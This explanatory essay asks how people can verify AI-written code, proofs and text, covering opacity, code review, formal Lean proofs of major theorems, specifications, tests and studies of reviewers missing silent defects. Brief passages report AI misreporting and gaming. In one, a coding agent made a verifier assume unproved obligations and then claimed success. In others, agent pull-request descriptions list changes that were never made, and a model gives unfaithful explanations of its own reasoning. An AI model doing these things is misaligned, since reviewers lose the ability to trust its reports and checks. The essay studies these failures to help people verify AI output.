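# Can humans verify code and text from AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect?

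## What does it mean to verify the output of a system you cannot inspect?

Verifying the output of an AI system means gathering evidence that would reveal an error if there were one, for example by reading a piece of code, running it, looking up a cited source or redoing a calculation. This matters more than it used to because language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) now write much of the code, documents and research that people have to approve, and nobody can follow in detail how a model arrived at a particular line. This problem is usually called opacity, and philosophers of science were already debating it in the 2000s in connection with computer simulations too long for anyone to check by hand.

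### How a language model writes

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these parameters by running a training procedure on enormous amounts of text, including code, rather than by writing rules. The procedure adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the function predicts the next word well. Further training then favours outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model generates code and prose in the same way. When a user asks for a Python function, for example, the model takes the request as input and computes a probability for every word or fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

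A model's parameter file contains billions of numbers, none of which stands for a decision such as "use a loop here". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies its Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The researchers built tools to trace which internal patterns lead to which words. Even for prompts of a few tens of words, the tools captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding what they showed took a few hours of human effort.

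The insides of these systems are at least partly readable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons, the small units that make up these networks, have a recognisable function. Preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, found that roughly 90% of neurons have a single main function, whereas a 2023 OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing what each unit responds to is still some way from knowing why the model wrote a particular line for a particular request, which depends on a great many units acting together. Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, once aimed at a full account of that kind but have turned to nearer goals, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and Lindsey's *Interpretability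 team priorities update* (2026), respectively.

### Secrecy, training and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* separates three reasons people can fail to follow a process. The first is secrecy. A company may keep its parameters and training data private, and disclosure would solve that. The second is the reader's lack of training. Someone who has never programmed cannot follow even a ten-line script, but could take a course or hire an expert. The third is scale and complexity. Even an expert with all of a model's parameters cannot turn billions of arithmetic operations into reasoning a person could follow. A language model can be opaque in all three ways at once, but scale is the hardest to overcome.

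The historical essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats Burrell's opacity of scale as a variant of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. Under Humphreys's 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so the same program can be opaque to a novice and clear to its author.

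*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) points out that the definition leaves unclear what counts as an element. If a simulation is divided into a few large pieces, a scientist may well know the result of each, so nothing is opaque. If it is divided into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) had already proposed treating the elements as steps in a justification and asking whether a person can access all of the steps and survey them, meaning check them in a finite time. Someone who holds a model's parameters can in principle access every step, but cannot survey them all.

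Beisbart finds even this too narrow, and language models are a reason to agree. The steps in a climate simulation solve equations that the scientists chose, so checking every step would show that the result follows from those equations. Checking every multiplication inside a language model would show only that the computer had multiplied correctly, not whether the Python the model wrote works. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which fits language models better. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person looking. If so, training readers better will not remove it.

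### One function, two questions

All of this concerns the process. What comes out of it may be perfectly legible. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that gives the number of days in a month, and gets this:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can read this function. The percent sign computes the remainder after a division, so the third line gives February 29 days in every year divisible by four. The last line gives 30 days to April, June, September and November, and 31 to the rest. A reader who knows the calendar will see that the function returns 29 for February 2100 when the right answer is 28, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. This kind of fault is called a silent defect. The function raises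 no error message, and it would pass a casual test because it is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099.

Finding the missing century rule took the code and the calendar, but no knowledge of the model. We can't tell from the code why the model left the rule out. Perhaps many similar functions in the training data omit it, or perhaps something else tipped the probabilities. Whatever the cause, whether the omission is a fault depends on the function's specification, the statement of what the code should do. If the specification covers only hotel bookings for the next ten years, the function is correct.

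The user's check of the month function was close to conclusive about that function, whichever system wrote it, but it provides very little evidence about whether the system will write a different function correctly. Suppose one system writes correct functions 95% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Both will often produce a correct function, so seeing a single one raises the odds that the user has the better system by a factor of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6.

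Much of the philosophical writing on opaque algorithms is about whether to trust an algorithm's future outputs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes two ways to justify belief in an output. One is to show the internal steps that led to it, and the other is to show that it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán prefers the second. Both rely on facts about the algorithm, which makes sense in scientific cases where the thing predicted is too distant in time or space to compare easily with the output. Durán also separates output accuracy, the correctness of the final result, from procedural accuracy, the correct execution of the steps. A person who reads the four-line month function can check its output accuracy directly, without examining how the system produced it.

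### What a reviewer asks an author

Software teams have an established routine for checking code that somebody else wrote. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which contains a written description and a line-by-line comparison of the new version with the old, called a diff. Colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and ask for improvements. The author replies and uploads revised versions until the team either merges the change into the shared code or abandons it. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft. They found that teams held reviews mainly to find defects, but that the key part of the work was understanding the change.

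Reviewers get much of that understanding by asking questions. In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) took 900 discussion threads from three open-source projects, each begun by a reviewer's question, and sorted them by what the reviewer needed to know. Of the seven needs they found, the most prominent were whether an alternative solution would be valid and whether the reviewer had understood the code correctly. In one exchange from 2015, a reviewer noticed that a test setup stored a key only if an earlier check succeeded, and asked whether there should be a default value. The code's author explained that the check itself fills in defaults when no keys exist, conceded that it could still fail, and promised to add an error for that case. The author knew how code outside the reviewer's view behaved and had an opinion about what should happen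 if it failed.

Reviewers routinely ask human authors what a change should achieve, what else they tried and what they tested. The answers count as evidence because the author did the work, even if people report their own reasoning imperfectly. A model will answer the same questions, and its answers may read just as well, but it is less certain that they describe what happened. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was not the method they had traced.

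Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computation that mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) claims that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, but the experiments in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggest that this is too sweeping. Researchers trained a model to make decisions according to certain preferences, then asked it about those preferences in a separate session. The model learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so, but much later than it learned to act on them. Between two snapshots of the model, the score for its decisions improved moderately, to 0.92,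 while the faithfulness of its self-reports rose sharply, to 0.83. Two versions of a model can therefore behave similarly but differ considerably in how accurately they describe themselves, and a reviewer who sees only the description cannot tell which version wrote it.

Pull request descriptions can also simply fail to match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and submits the changes itself. The scoring method rated 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as clearly mismatched with the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On a hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false and it missed nearly half of the real ones, so the true share could be rather different. The researchers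 also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was that the description included changes the code did not contain. Teams accepted 28.3% of the badly described requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers seem reluctant to accept badly described requests, though an observational study cannot show that the description was the reason.

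A reviewer can catch a phantom change, one that was reported but never made, by looking at the diff. If a model says "I added a test for leap years," the reviewer can check whether the test is there. But the diff offers no evidence for or against a claim about how the code was written, such as "I considered a lookup table and decided against it." When the author is a model, it is sensible to rely on answers that the code, a test run or a log can confirm, and to treat the rest as suggestions.

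### Two ways to decide wrongly

A review ends in a decision, which can be mistaken in either direction.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection: turning down the month function for a ten-year booking system |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance: approving the month function for pension payments that run past 2100 | Correct rejection |

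Strictness alone cannot eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections. A reviewer who approves nothing avoids every false acceptance but also rejects all the correct work. Scientific American's excerpt from *Spam*, a history of junk email, describes the same tradeoff for mail filters, which need some leeway because losing a legitimate message can seriously harm the user. In code review, a false acceptance is often the worse error because it can put a fault into a running service, while a false rejection means some rework.

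A false acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 70 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 90 of the 900 right ones. The 30 wrong functions that get through are 30% of all the wrong functions but only 3.6% of the 840 that the reviewer approved. The first figure measures the reviewer's skill, while the second also depends on how often the model is wrong.

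If the model improves until only 10 functions in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, three wrong functions get through, about 0.3% of those approved. But the reviewer now rejects 7 wrong functions and 99 right ones, so 93% of the rejections are mistaken, up from 56% before. After so many mistaken rejections, a reviewer may well start to check less carefully, which psychologists call automation complacency. The share of wrong functions that get through would then rise above 30%.

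## Which outputs can be checked without knowing how they were made?

The number of faults a reviewer misses depends partly on how hard the output is to check, and some outputs are so easy to check that reviewers miss almost none. Suppose someone asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. A person looking for those numbers by hand, dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, would try 22 primes before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which would reveal a wrong pair whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

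In computer science, a certificate is information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search that produced it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, a university might ask whether it can fit 400 exams into 30 time slots so that no student has two at once. Finding a timetable may take a very long search, but anyone with the enrolment lists can check a finished one for clashes.

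A "no" is harder to check. If the answer is that no such timetable exists, there is usually no short piece of evidence for it, so the university has to repeat the search or ask for a proof. Claims that something is the best or shortest are hard to check for the same reason. Adding up the distances will confirm that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest. People who can't inspect a system can therefore sometimes get answers that are much easier to check by changing the request, for example from "find the shortest route" to "find a route under 500 kilometres".

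### How a formal proof works

A mathematical proof is also a kind of certificate, but an ordinary one, written in prose for other mathematicians, can take experts months to check. A formal proof is one that a computer can check in full. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The most popular system for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. In Lean, the claim that 8,051 is not prime could look like this:

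```lean
def IsComposite (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = n

theorem composite_8051 : IsComposite 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first two lines define a composite number as the product of two numbers that are both greater than 1. The line beginning with "theorem" contains the statement that 8,051 is composite. The last line is the proof, which contains the two numbers and a command for Lean to do the arithmetic.

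Every proof also depends on axioms and a proof checker, neither of which appears on the page. Axioms are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. There are three standard ones, including one that allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. A user can ask Lean to list the axioms a given theorem depends on, which shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished parts that, as Abramov explains in *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), closes any goal. The proof checker, which Lean's users call the kernel, is a comparatively small program that accepts a finished proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

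Larger proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that people have already proved in Lean. Until recently, the obstacle to such proofs was the labour of writing out every step. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

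### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

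Mathematicians certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the result. The checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement.

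Others ran the checks themselves. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on servers at the University of Waterloo, that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every file. A second checker, nanoda, which shares no code with the kernel, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems involved and found no errors. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked the whole proof at MIT in less than 28 minutes.

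On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted that one too. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before most of them could understand why. A full account for human readers was still unfinished. The second draft of Rubinstein's own guide to the argument ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated but did not prove.

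### The part that someone does have to read

A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. In the example above, changing `1 < a` and `1 < b` to `0 < a` and `0 < b` would make every positive number composite, because every number is 1 times itself. Lean would then accept a proof that 7 is composite, since 7 = 1 × 7, and every step of the proof would be valid.

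Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives a subtler example: a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove, as with the composite numbers, is much more dangerous.

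For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was about as small as it could be. The formal statement is short, and the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) made it public before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to suit the proof. The risk was greater for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, which an AI system from the company Axiom proved in Lean in 2026. Stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but it is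 weaker evidence than having an expert read the definitions.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside one of those papers could easily think its main theorem had been checked.

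A valid Lean proof does not show that the prose proof it accompanies is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was fine. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also found mismatches between the prose and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the Lean code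 establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate step from the paper still has to check that step.

### When the checker itself has a bug

Proof checkers can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because its kernel was missing a check, as De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A week-old copy of nanoda, another proof checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

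People disagree about how much a second checker adds. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post from the week of the bug, compares it to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But within days, an AI specialised in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so they are not quite the kind of case the blog's author meant, but they suggest that separately written checkers tend to fail in different places.

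De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own consistency, and a translation of it into another programming language, Rust, to guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Both versions of con-leche accepted the Riemann proof. Using one checker to verify another is somewhat circular, and the consistency proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. Breitner, who supervised the work, had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). At least for now, people are more likely to be misled by a theorem statement that nobody read properly.

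### Why no tool can decide about every program

No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does what it should. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

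Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. A tool that could decide whether any given function returns the right number of days for every month would solve the same problem. For any program P, someone could write a function that first runs P, throws away the result, and then returns the right number of days. The function is correct if P stops, and incorrect if P runs forever, because then it never returns anything. The tool's verdict would therefore reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no procedure can always do that, so no such tool can exist.

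The theorem rules out only a procedure that handles every program and always gives an answer. Tools can still answer in many cases and give up on the rest, and people can still prove things about particular programs. When there are few possible inputs, a computer can try all of them. For example, a date function that only has to work from 1900 to 2199 has 3,600 combinations of year and month, which a computer can test in a moment.

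Reviewers can require anyone who submits a program to include a proof that it works, and reject programs without one. They then don't need a way to decide whether an arbitrary program works. The AI system has to find the proof, and a proof checker only has to check it, much as it is harder to find the factors of 8,051 than to check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

### What a correctness proof leaves open

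A correctness proof establishes that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, which testing normally cannot do. AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to produce such proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software, including encryption and secure network connections. The verification tool split the task into 49,280 small proof obligations and proved them all. Philipp estimates that one encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, and that a junior developer would have needed about six weeks to do the same work by hand.

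The collection still contained defects. In the code for SSH, a standard way to log in to another computer securely, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. No part of the specification covered their order, so every proof went through. The fault appeared only when the software tried to communicate with OpenSSH, an independently written program, and the first encrypted message failed. Another module encoded messages correctly for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrongly for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions revealed the error. For most of the modules, the proofs showed only that the code had no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, not that it computed the right result.

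*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting program to show how a specification can fall short. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The researchers worked with 182 small programs that all passed verification even though their specifications did not match their plain-English descriptions.

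Specifications can be wrong as well as incomplete. If a specification for the month function required 29 days in February of every year divisible by four, a verifier would approve the function that gets 2100 wrong. This is quite likely when the same model writes both the code and the specification, because it can make the same mistake in each. Agents can also weaken the check. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some of its obligations, it inserted a command that made the verifier assume them and then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed.

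Nobody can prove that a specification is right in the way they can prove that a program meets it, because the specification has to be compared with an intention in someone's head or a standard written in ordinary language. Software can help with the comparison. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request. Compared with showing a single model both the request and the specification, this mainly reduces false alarms about correct specifications, and it still misses some real mismatches. As *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues, the bottleneck moves from writing code and proofs to writing the right specification.

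Even so, reviewers have much less to read. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the machine code that a processor runs, so they would not miss a fault introduced while translating the program into machine code, as the proofs in Philipp's collection could. The AI-written proofs fill about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions and specifications. At 40 lines to a page, those definitions and specifications would fill 650 pages. Every line matters, but a team of experts can read that much.

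### What passing tests show

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If they match, the code gave the right result for that input, but conclusions about other inputs depend on how well the tests represent them. Much of a test suite's value comes from its author knowing which inputs are likely to cause errors. Over the 3,600 combinations of month and year from 1900 to 2199, the month function without the century rule is wrong only for February 1900 and February 2100. A hundred different combinations picked at random would include at least one of these about 5% of the time. Someone who knew about century years would try February 2100 first and find the fault with a single test.

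Even professionally assembled tests can be poor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for AI, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and others have tests that reject working code because it differs from the original solution in details that aren't in the task description.

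A change can also pass good tests and still not be something a project wants. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied this in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, an older set of tasks built from real problems in open-source projects and graded by automated tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written them.

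The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected code may work perfectly well, because it was rejected for being long-winded or not following the project's style standards, so this result does not mean that half the changes were faulty. Other changes did not properly fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. The models are also old by now. They came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and METR suggests that better instructions could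 solve many of the problems. We don't know how large the gap is for current models, but the reason for it remains, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

### From multiplication to advice

*Intent Formalization* (2026) arranges specifications on a scale from partial ones, such as tests, to complete ones. The table below arranges outputs in a similar way, starting with those that people can check almost entirely without considering who or what produced them.

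| Output | How to check it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with a short certificate, such as two factors or a timetable | Do the calculation | Whether they asked the right question |
| A formal proof of a theorem | Run several proof checkers | Whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should |
| A program with a correctness proof | Run the verifier | Whether the specification is right and complete, and whether things outside the proof matter, such as timing |
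| A program with tests | Run the tests | Untested inputs, missing requirements, ease of maintenance |
| A text with cited sources | Look up each source | Whether the sources are sound, and what the text leaves out |
| A research finding | Repeat the analysis or the experiment | Whether the method supports the conclusion |
| A forecast or strategic advice | Wait and see, where that is possible | Nearly everything, at the time of the decision |

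The order is rough, and a badly chosen set of tests may well be worth less than a short text with three good sources. A single document can also belong in several rows. If a model writes a market report, readers can check the arithmetic by asking for the data and the script that produced the figures, running the script, and testing it on numbers they already know. The recommendation on the last page still belongs in the bottom row, and anyone who acts on it straight away is relying largely on their own judgement of the market, or on the system that wrote it.

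## How often do reviewers catch faults in AI-written code?

When code has tests but no correctness proof, someone still has to look for the faults the tests miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. They asked 36 people to build small Python functions with an AI coding agent, which they had set up to deliver a faulty function in some tasks.

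Each participant worked through six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, failed visibly in another and contained a silent defect in the third. The visible failure was caught by the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the task with the silent defect, the function passed the checks but broke one requirement in the written brief.

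Participants could submit a function only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the brief and question the agent. These conditions are about as favourable as reviewers get, because the code was short, the specification was complete and the code was easy to test.

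The researchers obtained usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. In the other 43 they handed in a faulty function. Success varied enormously from task to task:

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up what each gym member owes | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |
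| Merge duplicate tags regardless of capital letters | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Build a waiting list with one place per member | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) |
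| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |

These percentages are rough because each task had about 12 attempts. The hardest defect was one extra character, `<=` where the code needed `<`. It made the function merge a class running from 9 to 10 with one running from 10 to 11 into a single class from 9 to 11, even though the two don't overlap. Haste alone doesn't explain why so many people missed this, since participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where most of them succeeded.

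### The missing refund

The refund defect shows why some checks are useless against a particular fault. A simplified function with the same defect could look like this:

```python
def balance(entries):
    total = 0
    for kind, amount in entries:
        if kind == "approved":
            total += amount
    return total
```

The function adds up the approved charges and skips everything else. It is right to skip a cancelled charge, because the member doesn't owe that money. A refund, however, should reduce the total. Here is what happens in three possible tests:

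| Test | Correct total | Faulty function's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

If the sample in the brief contains only approved charges, the faulty function will return the right answer every time it is run. Testing a cancelled charge is more thoughtful, since the brief has a rule about cancellations, but the correct and faulty functions both ignore cancellations and so give the same answer. Refunds are the only entries the two functions treat differently. A refund equal to the charge is a particularly good test because the tester knows the answer has to be zero, so 50 is obviously wrong.

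Some participants asked the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. The agent may well have tried a refund, but unless participants found out which inputs it had tried, they couldn't tell whether its reassurance was evidence about refunds.

### Where the checking went wrong

Nearly everyone checked something. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and logs to work out how far each person got, which accounts for all 43 of the faulty functions that participants handed in:

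| How far the participant got | Faulty functions handed in |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the sample | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the defect broke | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, nobody had examined any particular requirement. When participants did examine one, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks. The two remaining successes came from reading and editing the code directly. Better programmers probably choose better tests, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tests, but the refund example shows why tests would help.

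One participant who ran the sample tests and the required checks said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the sample test for the tag function never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 among those who had fixed the defect and 4.12 among those who had not.

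Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have worked somewhat better. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. These ratings help only when comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high were not noticeably more thorough than people who rated themselves low.

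Misplaced confidence of this kind goes back to early AI assistants. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned writing code rather than reviewing it and the assistant is long out of date.

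More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects in the 2026 experiment. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### What a warning changes

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three functions had actually performed. The share of participants who went beyond the compulsory checks hardly changed, going from about 92% to 91%, but they recognised the defect in 54% of the tasks, up from 31%. One participant, surprised to have failed a task that had seemed to go well, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on.

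Practice may explain part of the improvement, but reviewers at work rarely learn within the hour which of their last three approvals were mistakes. So the 28% from the first round is probably the better guide to how similar people would handle these defects without a warning.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but a single correct result may have been enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers accounted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came before a visible failure as on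 those that came after one.

### Judging a statement about the code

Because reading code is hard, some researchers suggest that people instead review short statements of what the code must do. One kind is an assertion, a line of code that stops the program with an error if a given condition is false. This helps only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw a series of functions, each with a plain-English description and an assertion about the function's result. The researchers used a balanced mix of correct and incorrect assertions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

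Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly.

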